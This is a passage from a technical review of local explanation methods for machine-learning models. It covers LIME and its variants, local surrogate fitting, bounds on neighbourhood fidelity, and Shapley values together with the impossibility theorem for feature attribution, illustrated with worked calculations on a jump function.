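LIME uses x only to look up its bins, so any two inputs that share all their bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. The fitted linear model also gives these inputs the same value, but f usually varies among them, so that value cannot equal f(x) for all of them. Completeness fails for the same reason. *ABLE* (2025), which proposes another way to build local models, requires an explanation to stay nearly the same when x changes slightly. Tabular LIME meets this requirement inside a bin but can fail badly at its edge, as the switch from 10 to −10 showed.

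LIME also measures closeness by the number of matching features. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues give an example with x = (1, 1, 1). A sample at (1, 1, 10000) matches x in two features, and a sample at (1, 2, 2) matches it in one, assuming 1 and 2 fall into different bins. The first sample gets the higher weight, although it is 9,999 units from x and the second is 1.4 units away.

Even this kind of closeness has little effect on a sample's weight at the default bandwidth. A sample that matches x in no features gets 51% of the weight of one that matches in every feature, however many features there are. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives the default as ¾√m instead of √(0.75m), which would lower that relative weight to 41%. With ten features and four bins per feature, the average sample matches x in 2.5 features before weighting and about 2.6 after. Only one sample in a million shares all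 ten bins with x, so only about one run in 200 would draw one.

This is far from LIME's stated aim of matching f near x. Ribeiro and colleagues defined the weight by the distance between x and the altered input z, but the default code for tabular data uses the distance between the rows of ones and zeros. Ribeiro and colleagues also suggested estimating an explanation's faithfulness from the samples and showing users the result. With samples from the whole range of the data, a good score would mean that the linear model imitates f across the population, not specifically near x.

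Tabular LIME is therefore local only in the per-input sense, and inputs that fall in the same bins share an explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest using more bins, or turning binning off, if the exact value of x matters. More bins would narrow the set of inputs that share an explanation, but the coefficient would still compare x's bin with the rest of the range.

### Text and images

LIME doesn't use bins for text and images, because a word or image patch is either present or absent. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, study the text version, which deletes random words and weights each sample by how many were deleted. For a linear model, a word's coefficient is roughly 1.36 times the model's weight for that word times the word's TF-IDF value, a measure of how frequent the word is in the document and how rare it is elsewhere. The bandwidth can again change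 a coefficient's sign. In one review, the word "came" counted against the prediction at a small bandwidth and in favour of it at a larger one. The image version replaces random patches, by default with their average colour. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, show that for a linear model, a patch's coefficient is the sum over its pixels of the model's weight for each pixel times that pixel's difference from the replacement colour. A patch that already looks like its replacement therefore gets a coefficient near zero, even if the model relies on it heavily.

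### GLIME and later work

Another problem is that LIME samples at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) measured this in *GLIME* by comparing the 20 highest-scoring patches from different runs on 100 photographs. Even with more than 2,000 samples per run, only about 40% of the patches selected by either of two runs were selected by both.

GLIME attributes the instability of LIME's image explanations to the sample weights. A sample with k missing patches has the weight exp(−k/σ²), with σ = 0.25 by default, so one missing patch reduces the weight to about 10⁻⁷. In a picture with 20 patches, a typical sample lacks ten of them and has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. With weights this small, the regression's penalty dominates the fit and pulls the coefficients towards zero. GLIME instead builds the weights into the sampling. It keeps each patch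 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)) and counts all samples equally. This version approaches the same limit as LIME, and its explanations were stable after 200 to 400 samples.

The fix is sensible, but the problem it addresses may not arise under LIME's default settings. Garreau and Mardaoui describe the default image code as using cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two rows of ones and zeros. Under their formula, a sample with half its patches missing has a weight of about 0.5, not 10⁻⁷⁰. Default weights on tabular data are never tiny either. Tan and colleagues also prove bounds on how many samples are enough for each method. LIME's bound is exponentially larger, but LIME may not need that many samples.

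Tan and colleagues offer a second version to improve locality, since faster convergence to the same limit does not. It adds random noise to x itself, so the samples surround x and no longer depend on a replacement colour. Ordinary LIME's samples lay about 0.7 times the length of x from it, with the picture treated as a vector of pixel values.

Much of the later work also changes the sampling. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) catalogues variants that draw samples from models of the data or from the neighbours of x. *Green LIME* (2025) uses experimental design methods to reduce the number of queries, each of which requires running the model. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* samples from a ball around x and fits a curved model instead of a linear one. This gave lower errors than LIME on a diabetes dataset and a wine dataset.

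"LIME" now refers to several algorithms. *Green LIME* describes the original as drawing samples from a normal distribution centred on x, but the default tabular code does not do this. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a version with 200 normally distributed perturbations and a kernel width of 0.1. The formula for binned LIME does not apply to such versions, and a benchmark result for one of them may not hold for another.

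The most developed recent theory, from Koriche, Lagniez and Tran's *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), keeps the ones and zeros but requires the explanation to equal f(x) exactly at x. The explanation is a linear function with at most s non-zero weights. In their example, a loan applicant gets an interest rate of 8%, and the explanation assigns −3 points to a low debt ratio and +11 points to a short credit history.

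A good explanation in their sense has a low relevance error. To calculate it, one takes all the altered inputs to which the explanation assigns the same value as to x, and averages the squared difference between the model's outputs there and f(x), up to a constant. Minimising this error is computationally intractable for neural networks. Koriche and colleagues therefore minimise the fidelity error, the average squared gap between the explanation and f, and prove that

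relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−γ))^s × fidelity error

Here γ sets how quickly an input's probability falls with each feature that differs from x. With five non-zero weights, the multiplier is 32 if all inputs are equally likely (γ = 0) and 1.27 if γ = 3. The guarantee is therefore much stronger when the neighbourhood is tight.

In their experiments, LIME consistently failed to reproduce f(x), and its relevance error was higher than that of their own methods. The higher relevance error is unsurprising, because LIME is not designed to minimise it. LIME sometimes had the lower fidelity error, which they attributed to its not having to reproduce f(x).

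This theory supplies the target and the guarantee that LIME lacked, but it still defines the neighbourhood of x by the number of matching features. Numerical features must first be converted into yes-or-no conditions, such as an income above €65,000. An applicant who earns €1 less than that threshold is then as far from x as an otherwise identical applicant with no income.

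## Fitting a simple model in a small neighbourhood

The direct remedy is to keep LIME's weighted linear regression but fit it to points near x, with distance measured in the features' own units, and read off the slopes. MAPLE does much the same with its tree-based weights, and turning off LIME's binning gives a version of this method. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues compare the procedure to a first-order Taylor approximation, the straight line that approximates a smooth function near a point, and the connection can be proved in a few lines.

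### The slopes tend to the gradient

Write each sampled point as z = x + σu, where σ is the bandwidth and u is a random vector with mean zero and covariance matrix C. Fitting the linear model means choosing a and b to minimise

E[ (f(z) − a − b·(z − x))² ]

and the standard least-squares solution for the slopes is

b = (σ²C)⁻¹ E[ σu f(x + σu) ]

If f is smooth, with second derivatives no larger than M, Taylor's theorem gives

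f(x + σu) = f(x) + σ∇f(x)·u + R, with |R| ≤ ½Mσ²|u|²

where ∇f(x) is the gradient, the list of f's slopes at x. Substitute this into the formula for b. The constant f(x) contributes nothing, because u averages to zero. The middle term contributes exactly ∇f(x), because the average of uuᵀ is C, which cancels. The remainder R is of order σ², and the formula multiplies it by σ and divides it by σ², so it contributes an error of order σ. The slopes therefore tend to the gradient as the neighbourhood shrinks. The same limit holds for weighted points from a dataset if the data have a smooth, positive density at x, since such a density is nearly constant across a small enough neighbourhood.

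So the method has a target and a guarantee, at least for smooth models. A decision tree is constant inside each of its boxes, so its fitted slopes tend to zero at almost every input as the neighbourhood shrinks. Anyone who wants only the gradient of a smooth f can estimate it without regression by changing each feature slightly in turn, which takes just m + 1 queries. (A later section discusses how useful a gradient is as an explanation.) The regression is more useful at wider bandwidths, where, if the points are Gaussian, its slopes equal f's average slope across the neighbourhood. This follows from the same identity that connects C-LIME with SmoothGrad.

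### A neighbourhood that straddles the jump

An average slope describes f well only if the slope is nearly the same throughout the neighbourhood. As an example, we again use the jump function, which equals 2x₂² for positive x₁ and −x₂² otherwise, with the instance x = (−0.1, 2), just to the left of the jump. The data are standard normal, and the weights are exp(−distance²/σ²) with σ = 0.5.

Weighting a standard normal feature in this way produces another normal distribution, with a mean of 8/9 of the feature's value in x and a standard deviation of 1/3. For feature 1 the mean is −0.089, so 39.5% of the weight lies at positive x₁, on the far side of the jump. For feature 2 the mean is 1.778.

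The weight is a product of one factor per feature, so the features stay independent, and the fitted slope for feature 2 is f's average slope in x₂. To the left of the jump that slope is −2x₂, which averages −3.56. To the right it is 4x₂, which averages 7.11. Combining the two sides gives

(3 × 0.395 − 1) × 2 × 1.778 ≈ 0.66

The true slope at x is −4. If x₂ rises by 0.1, the output falls by 0.41, but the fitted model predicts a small increase. The fitted model is also inaccurate at x itself, where it outputs 0.62 and f outputs −4.

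Shrinking the bandwidth eventually fixes this:

| σ | Weight beyond the jump | Fitted slope, feature 1 | Fitted slope, feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39.5% | 11.3 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 7.9% | 24.9 | −3.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 2.5 | −3.97 |
| 0.02 | 0.0% | 0.0 | −4.00 |
| True slope at x | | 0 | −4 |

As the neighbourhood narrows, the slope for feature 1 more than doubles before it falls to zero, because the same jump of about 12 occurs over a shorter distance. A large slope correctly indicates that feature 1 matters nearby, but it doesn't predict the effect of a small change, which is either zero or the whole jump.

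Ghalebikesabi and colleagues fitted such models by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients, and got misleading scores when x₁ was between −0.4 and 0. They also found that the score for feature 2 drifted towards zero at large values of x₁, where there are few data points to fit.

Narrow neighbourhoods make that shortage worse. In the example, 10,000 weighted data points make the fit about as precise as 390 equally weighted ones would at σ = 0.5, and only three at σ = 0.05. The usual remedy is to create new points by adding noise to x, but these may be impossible. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, added Gaussian noise to five numerical features of US census records. About 73% of the resulting points broke a physical constraint, mostly by having a negative capital gain or loss. Preserving the correlations between features did not help.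 A smaller bandwidth would not help much either, because capital gain and capital loss are both zero for most people, and symmetric noise around zero is negative half the time. Resampling from the 150 nearest real records produced no violations.

### If the simple model fits, why not use it?

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also repeat a more general objection, usually credited to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. If the simple model g approximates f well, people should use g instead, since they can understand it. Otherwise, they have little reason to trust conclusions about f drawn from g.

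The first half of the dilemma assumes that g fits everywhere, but g may fit only near x. The linear model that matches the jump function near (2, 2) fails on the other side of the jump. Around (−2, 2), a different linear model fits well, with a slope of −4 in feature 2. Neither model could replace f, but each describes f well near its own point.

The second half is more convincing. It means that a local surrogate should come with a measure of its fit near x, and the example shows how bad that fit can be. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues add that even a good surrogate is only a translation of f, so any statement about its coefficients is about the translation. This seems overstated for linear fits. With Gaussian points, each coefficient is f's average slope across the neighbourhood, even if the linear model fits poorly. The 0.66 is such an average, but it combines slopes of opposite sign, so it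 isn't what someone asking about x would want to know.

### A bound for a whole collection of surrogates

The reply to Rudin is to use a collection of simple models, one for each instance, instead of a single simple model. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020) examines how complex such a collection is and what its quality implies about f.

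The usual measure of quality is neighbourhood fidelity. Let D be the data distribution, N_x the neighbourhood distribution around x, and g_x the surrogate fitted at x. Then

NF = E over x from D, and x′ from N_x, of (f(x′) − g_x(x′))²

This takes a real case x, fits a surrogate there and tests it on a nearby artificial point x′. Li and colleagues swap the roles to define mirrored neighbourhood fidelity:

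MNF = E over x from D, and x′ from N_x, of (f(x) − g_x′(x))²

The mirrored version takes the surrogate from the nearby point and tests it on the real case. Lower is better for both measures, despite the name. Li and colleagues prefer the mirrored version partly because f can be erratic on artificial points, and a surrogate that has to match f there may fit real cases less well.

Their main theorem bounds f's expected squared error on new data. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

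test error ≤ training error + MNF + ρR

R is the Rademacher complexity of the class of simple models, which measures how well its members can match random plus and minus signs on the training data. For linear models it shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of training cases. The factor ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap:

ρ = ∫ √( (1/n) Σ pᵢ(x′)² ) dx′

where pᵢ is the density of the neighbourhood distribution around training case i. If all the neighbourhoods are identical, ρ is 1. If no two overlap, ρ is √n, which cancels the shrinkage in R and makes the bound useless.

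The idea behind the proof is easiest to see if f is approximated by K separate linear pieces. The error then has two parts, one from the approximation and one that grows with K. Local surrogates amount to infinitely many pieces, one per input, so a bound that depends on the number of pieces is infinite. Li and colleagues show that ρ can replace the number of pieces, because surrogates with overlapping neighbourhoods cannot differ much on average.

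In a simple setting where each neighbourhood holds a fixed share of the data, ρ is one over the square root of that share. With 10,000 training cases and 1% of them in each neighbourhood, ρ is 10 and ρR is about 10/√10,000, or 0.1. A single linear model fitted to 100 cases, the number in each neighbourhood, would give the same value.

The theorem also shows that Rudin's dilemma is a matter of degree. If ρ is 1 and MNF is low, one simple model does well everywhere, and people should use it. As f gets more complicated, the neighbourhoods have to shrink to keep MNF low, and ρ rises.

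A second theorem concerns methods such as MAPLE, which reuse one dataset for all their surrogates instead of drawing new points for each, so the surrogates may overfit. The theorem bounds their MNF on new data by their MNF on the training data plus the same ρR, so wider neighbourhoods give a stronger guarantee. In *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability*, a less technical account of the work, Nagarajan and Li (2021) describe tests with neural networks on several regression datasets. At a neighbourhood width of about 1, ρ grew only about as fast as n^0.2 and the training MNF stayed reasonably low. The gap between training and test MNF also narrowed as the neighbourhoods widened. Nagarajan and Li concede that the bounds become prohibitively large for high-dimensional data.

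Both theorems are about averages over the data distribution. Most inputs to the jump function are far enough from the jump for a narrow fit to work well, so the average can be good even when the surrogate at (−0.1, 2) has the wrong sign. Both theorems therefore give little assurance about the explanation of a single loan decision.

### Surrogates that bend

If a straight line fits badly, one can try a more flexible shape. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* proposes HF-LIME, which builds the surrogate from hinge functions, such as max(0, xⱼ − t), which is zero up to a threshold t and then rises in a straight line. Sums and products of hinges can follow curves and interactions. HF-LIME also draws its points directly from a ball around x, at distances that follow the chosen weights, so it does not use queries on distant points that have little weight. This sampling scheme comes from LEMON, an earlier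 method that fits a linear model.

The experiments used five tabular datasets, three kinds of black-box model and six neighbourhood widths. The score was the root mean squared error (RMSE) on 50,000 new points from the neighbourhood. On average, LEMON's error was 47% below LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 65% below LIME's and 32% below LEMON's. LEMON and HF-LIME share a sampling scheme, so LEMON's improvement over LIME comes roughly from better sampling, and HF-LIME's further improvement roughly from the curved surrogate.

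HF-LIME did not always have the lowest error. For a neural network on the breast cancer data, at LIME's default width, its error was 0.287, compared with 0.228 for LEMON. One of its largest gains was for a random forest on the diabetes data at a width of 0.1, where its error was 0.009, compared with 0.036 for LEMON and 0.072 for LIME.

The better fit makes the surrogate harder to interpret. To get one score per feature, HF-LIME adds up the coefficients of all the hinges that involve the feature. But a hinge that is flat at x still counts towards this sum, and a hinge that falls as the feature rises counts with the wrong sign. For instance, |x₁| is the sum of max(0, x₁) and max(0, −x₁), each with a coefficient of 1, so feature 1 scores 2, although the slope is 1 when x₁ is positive and −1 when it is negative. The scores can therefore misdescribe the surrogate even when it imitates f very well.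 It would be better to report the surrogate's slope at x.

### Agreement at the instance itself

Koriche and colleagues require the linear surrogate to equal f(x) at x, a condition they call anchoring. Their bound, which limits relevance error to (1 + e^(−γ))^s times the fidelity error, relies on this condition.

To prove the bound, let A be the set of altered inputs to which the explanation assigns the same value as to x. Anchoring makes that value f(x), so on A the gap between f and f(x) is the same as the gap between f and the explanation. The relevance error is therefore the fidelity error averaged over A. An average over part of a distribution is at most the overall average divided by that part's probability. A includes every input that matches x on the s features with non-zero weights. Each feature matches with probability 1/(1 + e^(−γ)), so A has probability at least (1 + e^(−γ))^(−s),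 which gives the bound.

It works in one direction only. An explanation can have a low relevance error and still imitate f badly outside A.

Koriche and colleagues tested the idea on neural networks for 16 datasets, using ten instances per dataset and five non-zero weights. They set γ = 1, so about a quarter of the features in a typical sample differ from x. LIME's value at x differed from f(x) in all 160 cases. On outputs from −1 to 1, its average error ranged from 0.026 on one dataset to 0.783 on another. In 7 of the 80 classification cases, the error exceeded 1, which is more than half the distance between the two classes.

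Where LIME had the lower fidelity error, its advantage grew with the gap between its prediction and the black box's at x, with a correlation of 0.92. Its relevance error was higher than that of anchored explanations on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other, with a median ratio of 1.3. More data did not help LIME. On the four datasets where the researchers varied the sample size, anchored explanations from 100 samples had a lower relevance error than LIME's from 100,000.

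This is a good reason to check any surrogate at x, which takes one query and would have exposed the bad fit to the jump function. It is a weaker reason to use anchoring as a fix. With continuous features and points spread symmetrically around x, forcing an ordinary linear fit through f(x) moves the whole line up or down without changing any slope, so a slope with the wrong sign would still have the wrong sign.

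### Surrogates of the nearest boundary

A classifier may give every point near x the same class, which leaves a simple model nothing to fit. *ABLE* (Adversarially Bracketed Local Explanation) therefore looks for the closest part of the decision boundary. It makes 150 noisy copies of x, all within a distance of 0.2. For each copy it runs an adversarial attack, a search for a small change that flips the predicted class, and then a second attack that flips the class back. The two resulting points lie close together on opposite sides of the boundary. *ABLE* then fits a logistic regression to all 300 points and uses it as the surrogate.

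Suppose a classifier returns "yes" whenever x₁ is positive. For inputs at x₁ = 0.05 and x₁ = 2, ABLE's pairs of points end up on either side of zero, so the two surrogates are nearly the same. ABLE can report which features would flip the decision, but its coefficients do not show whether a small change would be enough.

The researchers compared ABLE with LIME and three of its variants on six datasets and three types of neural network. They measured fidelity by R², the share of the variation in f's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. The best version of ABLE averaged 0.906, against 0.502 for LIME and 0.612 for the best LIME variant. ABLE's explanations were also a little more stable under small changes to x. Three of the four versions of ABLE, including the best one, use the model's gradients, so they need more than black-box access. The fourth only queries the model, and it averaged 0.831.

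The gap in R² is hard to interpret because the researchers scored the methods on different points. They scored ABLE on points within 0.2 of x, and each other method on points from its own sampling procedure, which for LIME cover a much wider region. Some of ABLE's lead may come from a neighbourhood that is easier to fit.

### Fidelity to which points?

Burger measured how much a surrogate's error depends on the points used to score it. The black-box model was a neural network trained on two interlocking crescents of points. Burger picked 50 inputs where the network was almost undecided between the classes, fitted a logistic surrogate to 3,000 noisy copies of each, and scored it on 4,500 new copies. The mean squared difference between the surrogate's probabilities and the network's was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood, but about twice as high, 0.1094, within 0.3 of the input.

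The overall figure hides this because only 4.3% of the scoring points lay within 0.3 of the instance, while 78.3% were more than 0.7 away. To judge whether such errors are large, Burger compares them with those of a simple reference predictor r:

Target-Model Skill = 1 − (error of g) / (error of r)

A surrogate scores 1 if it matches f exactly and 0 if it is only as accurate as r. With a constant prediction as r, the surrogates' average score was 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.258 close to the instance. R² is this score with r set to f's average on the scoring points, so the choice of points affects both the surrogate's error and r's error.

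Burger chose a hard case, because the instances all lay on a curved boundary and the noise had a standard deviation of 1, while the crescents span only about three units by one and a half. But distant points dominate in ordinary tabular data too. With 13 features, as in the wine data that HF-LIME used, a typical draw from a Gaussian neighbourhood lies about 3.6 standard deviations from x. HF-LIME's comparison was fairer than ABLE's because it evaluated all methods on the same kind of points, but its errors still measure fit across the whole neighbourhood much better than fit at the centre.

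A surrogate's coefficients remain uncertain even when it fits the model well in the right neighbourhood. In another experiment, Burger explained a random forest's predictions for 250 census records by fitting a surrogate to real records near each one. Burger then shuffled each feature's values separately within the neighbourhood, which breaks the links between features, and fitted the surrogate again. Its mean squared error on held-out neighbours rose only from 0.00642 to 0.00656, but the top feature changed in 20% of cases. Redrawing the neighbourhood alone changed the top feature in 8% of cases. Using LIME's own sampling changed it in 90%, but also raised the error to 0.01718.

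Burger points out that when f is curved or its features interact, two linear models can fit about equally well yet describe different aspects of it. Correlated features cause the same problem, because shifting weight from one to the other can leave a regression's outputs almost unchanged. A low error therefore justifies using the surrogate to predict f for similar records, but the ranking of features needs a separate check, such as refitting on several fresh samples.

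## What population-based Shapley values say about behaviour near a point

Shapley values come from comparing x with the whole population, not from fitting anything near x, so a bad local fit cannot affect them. We can calculate them exactly for the jump function, which equals 2x₂² when x₁ is positive and −x₂² otherwise, and see what we can learn from them about nearby inputs.

### The scores for the jump function

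As before, both features are independent and standard normal, and x = (x₁, 2). The average of x₂² is 1, so the formula for positive x₁ gives 2 on average and the other formula gives −1. Each applies to half the population.

| Features kept | Expected output if x₁ > 0 | Expected output if x₁ ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Feature 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Feature 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 8 | −4 |

When x₁ is positive, each feature adds 1.5 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so both have a Shapley value of 3.75, the average. When x₁ is negative, feature 1 has a value of −3.75 and feature 2 has a value of −0.75. Only the sign of x₁ affects these values, so feature 1 gets the same 3.75 at x₁ = 0.05, where a small decrease would take the output from 8 to −4, and at x₁ = 2, where the same decrease would not change the output. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues observed the same flat pattern when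 they ran SHAP on this function.

Feature 2 causes a different problem. For positive x₁ its score works out at 1.25(x₂² − 1), while the slope of f in x₂ is 4x₂:

| Instance | Output | Slope in feature 2 | Score of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 8 | 8 | 3.75 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| (2, 0.5) | 0.5 | 2 | −0.94 |
| (2, −2) | 8 | −8 | 3.75 |

At (2, 1) the score is zero because x₂² equals its population average, although the output is rising steeply. At (2, 0.5) and (2, −2) the score and the slope have opposite signs. Someone at (2, −2) who raised x₂ because the score was positive would lower the output.

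*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives an even simpler case. A model with one feature returns 2 for a person with x = 1, and its average output is 0, so the feature's Shapley value is 2. Increasing x further would not raise the model's output, but the person, who knows that 1 is already a rather high value, may conclude that it would.

### A comparison with strangers

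All of these scores are calculated correctly. According to *Explainable AI for survival analysis* (2024), they measure how far setting feature j to its value in x shifted the prediction from the average. In the jump function with positive x₁, the expected output rises from 0.5 to 8 as a randomly drawn point takes on the feature values of x, and feature 1 accounts for half of that increase on average.

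The same source objects that the starting point may not match the model's prediction for anyone. In the men-only hiring model, for example, the average output is 0.9, while every applicant gets either 0 or 1. The objection has some force if a user pictures an "average applicant", but less if they picture comparing with many real applicants and averaging the results.

Very few of these comparisons take place near x. In a random order of 20 features, feature j is equally likely to take any position, so it comes last, when all the other features already have their values in x, in only one order in 20. Even then, feature j changes from a randomly chosen individual's value, which may be far from its value in x. Amoukou and Brunel therefore object that averaging over all the coalitions makes the contribution less local.

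A feature's contributions can also cancel across orderings. Suppose f(x) = x₁ − 2x₁x₂, the features are independent with mean zero, and x = (1, 1). Feature 1 contributes 1 when it is added first and −1 when it is added second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 0. Yet with x₂ fixed at 1, f(x) = −x₁, so the output falls by exactly as much as x₁ rises.

The axioms do not make Shapley values local, because they determine only how v is divided among the features. They are satisfied equally well whether v is computed from points across the population or from points near the one being explained. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) formulates the scores so that they depend only on the masked function, which assigns an output to each coalition. The scores therefore cannot contain any information about f that the masked function lacks, and making them local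 requires changing v.

### The impossibility theorem

A score that is sometimes misleading may still be useful overall. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) examine how much one can infer from such scores about counterfactual model behaviour, meaning the model's output for inputs other than x. They treat the inference as a hypothesis test.

Fix an instance x, a feature j and a distance δ. The user wants to know which of two claims about f is true when feature j moves by at most δ and the other features stay fixed. Let F₀ be the set of models for which the first claim is true, and F₁ the set for which the second is true. For example, F₀ could contain the models whose output rises with feature j near x, and F₁ those whose output falls.

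A test h takes the feature scores Φ(f, x) and returns the probability with which the user answers "F₁". Its quality depends on two numbers:

specificity = lowest value of 1 − h(Φ(f, x)) over all f in F₀

sensitivity = lowest value of h(Φ(f, x)) over all f in F₁

Specificity and sensitivity are each the lowest chance of a correct answer across the models in the relevant set. A user who ignores the scores and answers "F₁" with probability p has a specificity of 1 − p and a sensitivity of p. These sum to 1, so a useful test must have a sum greater than 1.

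The theorem covers attribution methods that satisfy both completeness and a form of linearity. Completeness means that the scores sum to f(x) minus the average output under the reference distribution. The linearity condition applies to additive models, which are sums of one-feature functions, f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + gₘ(xₘ). It requires the score of feature j to be the same as if gⱼ were the entire model.

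Marginal Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Conditional Shapley values lack this kind of linearity when features are correlated. For example, the men-only hiring model does not use lifting, yet lifting scored 0.05 under the conditional reference. The theorem still applies to conditional Shapley values when the features are independent, because they then equal the marginal values.

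The set-up also assumes that the reference distribution puts some probability on values of feature j more than δ from its value in x. The class of possible models must be rich enough to include models that behave identically near x and differently further away. Bilodeau and colleagues describe the required richness as moderate and note that neural networks easily meet this requirement.

Under these conditions, for every complete and linear method and every test h,

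specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

so no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing.

### Changing the model where nobody is looking

The proof works by changing f far from x until the scores come out as desired. In an additive model, linearity lets us consider gⱼ alone. Completeness then determines its score, since there is only one feature to receive the whole difference:

Φⱼ(f, x) = gⱼ(xⱼ) − average of gⱼ

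The behaviour of gⱼ near x does not determine the average of gⱼ. If a share q of the reference distribution lies outside the neighbourhood of x, adding a constant c to gⱼ there raises the average by qc and so lowers the score by qc. By choosing c, we can produce any score without changing f near x.

Suppose a single feature has a standard normal reference distribution, with x = 0 and δ = 1. For every input t between −1 and 1, one model returns t and another returns −t. Both return 0 at x, but the first is rising there and the second is falling. Outside the neighbourhood, where 31.7% of the population lies, both return −3.15. Each model's average over the population is then −1, so both give the feature a score of +1. If the constant is +3.15 instead, both scores are −1. Replacing each jump with a steep ramp, and adjusting the constant slightly to keep the scores the same, would give continuous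 models that a neural network could represent.

Both models have the same score a, so a test based on that score returns "F₁" with the same probability, h(a), for each. Its specificity is therefore at most 1 − h(a) and its sensitivity at most h(a), which gives the bound. The bound still holds if we add the same functions of other features to both models. It also holds if the test uses f(x) or the reference distribution, because the models share those as well.

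SHAP satisfies both completeness and linearity, so the argument does not require them to conflict. SHAP's scores also match its definition exactly. But the average output contains information about the entire population, which cannot be separated from information about the neighbourhood using a single number.

### Simple models

The worst case is a demanding standard, since few trained models have been deliberately altered far from x to mislead a user. The scores might describe behaviour near x better for ordinary functions.

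Yet the score and the slope often have different signs, even for simple functions that weren't designed to mislead. One example is the quadratic f(x) = ax + bx² at x = 1, with a standard normal reference distribution. The average output is b, so the feature's score is (a + b) − b = a, while the slope is a + 2b. If a and b are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the score and the slope have different signs with probability arctan(2)/π, or about 35%.

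The sign is still right 65% of the time, which is better than chance but would be a poor basis for advising a loan applicant. The theorem rules out a guarantee for every model in a rich class, but scores may be right more often than not across the models people actually train, and how often is an empirical question.

In the quadratic, the signs always agree if |b| is less than half of |a|, in other words if the function is close enough to a straight line. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove a general version for methods that compare x with a single baseline input x′. They require completeness, linearity and sensitivity, which gives a score of zero to any feature that f does not use. For a smooth f, the scores then equal

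∇f(x) × (x − x′) + remainder

with the multiplication done feature by feature. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and small changes in f cause only proportionally small changes in the scores, the remainder is at most LdM/2. Here d is the number of features, M is the largest curvature of f, and L limits how strongly the scores react to changes in f.

When M is small, dividing a feature's score by its distance from the baseline gives roughly its slope. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because limiting the curvature everywhere prevents the kind of rearrangement that the proof relies on. Taimeskhanov and Garreau nonetheless regard completeness and sensitivity as overly restrictive, since these axioms push every smooth attribution method towards the same answer. For nearly linear models, that agreement seems to be an advantage. But users rarely know how curved their black-box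 model is, and they tend to ask for explanations when the model is complicated. Günther and colleagues cite the impossibility theorem to support a broader conjecture, examined in a later section, that only simple functions admit useful local explanations at every input.

### Recourse and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues apply their results to tasks that people commonly expect explanations to help with, including recourse and the detection of spurious features.

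In the recourse task, the user wants to know which way to move a feature to get a higher output. The correct answer depends on whether the model's average output is higher over values up to δ above the current one or over values up to δ below it. In the spurious-feature task, the user wants to know whether it is true that no small change to a feature affects the output.

The theorem covers SHAP and Integrated Gradients but not plain gradients, which are not complete. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, restate another result by Bilodeau and colleagues, which shows that the gradient can distinguish models whose output barely changes near x from models whose output changes by more than a set amount, provided the function is smooth and the neighbourhood is small. At x₁ = 0.05 in the jump function, the gradient is zero and would give the wrong answer.

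Bilodeau and colleagues' main practical conclusion is that, once the task is defined, repeatedly evaluating the model can outperform many of the more complex attribution methods. To find out whether a feature matters near a point, one changes it by small random amounts and looks at the outputs.

Suppose we want to know whether moving x₁ by up to 0.5 changes the output of the jump function. At x₁ = 0.05, a random move within that range crosses the jump 45% of the time, so the chance that 20 random queries all miss it is less than 1 in 100,000. At x₁ = 2, the queries correctly find no change. The Shapley scores at these two points were identical. Direct queries are less reliable when the change is confined to a small part of the neighbourhood. If it affects 1% of the values, 20 queries all miss it 82% of the time, and it takes about 300 queries to reduce that to 5%.

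Whoever computes SHAP values can make these queries, since Kernel SHAP itself queries the model many times. The theorem matters most to the applicant who receives the explanation, because they usually cannot query the model and may see only the scores.

Later work on recourse supports this concern using data about people. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) examines 23,459 individuals who received an unfavourable prediction from a boosted-tree model. A feature is responsive if the person could obtain the desired prediction by changing it. Attribution methods failed to highlight such features. Good advice would name features that are responsive, that work once they pass some threshold, and that most people know whether to raise or lower. Nobody received an explanation in which every highlighted feature met these conditions. The standard is strict, since one unhelpful feature is enough to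 fail it, but a list that mixes helpful and unhelpful features is of limited use to someone who cannot tell them apart.

### Leaving the axioms behind

Some researchers have responded by building methods that the theorem does not cover. *Prospector Heads* (2024) cites the theorem as a main motivation for an attribution method that is deliberately neither complete nor linear. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which scores the internal parts of language models, includes a short proof that its method lacks both properties. The method only compares scores with each other, so adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing it computes. Their sum therefore has no fixed relation to any difference between outputs.

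A theorem's conclusion can still hold for a method that doesn't satisfy its premises. LIME for tabular data violates completeness, but its coefficient for feature j is the average output in x's bin minus the average output in the other bins. If we add a constant to f wherever feature j falls outside x's bin, we can give the coefficient any value without changing f inside the bin. The construction used against SHAP therefore also works against LIME, provided the neighbourhood fits inside the bin. The problem depends on how much weight a method gives to outputs far from x, which dropping an axiom does not reduce.

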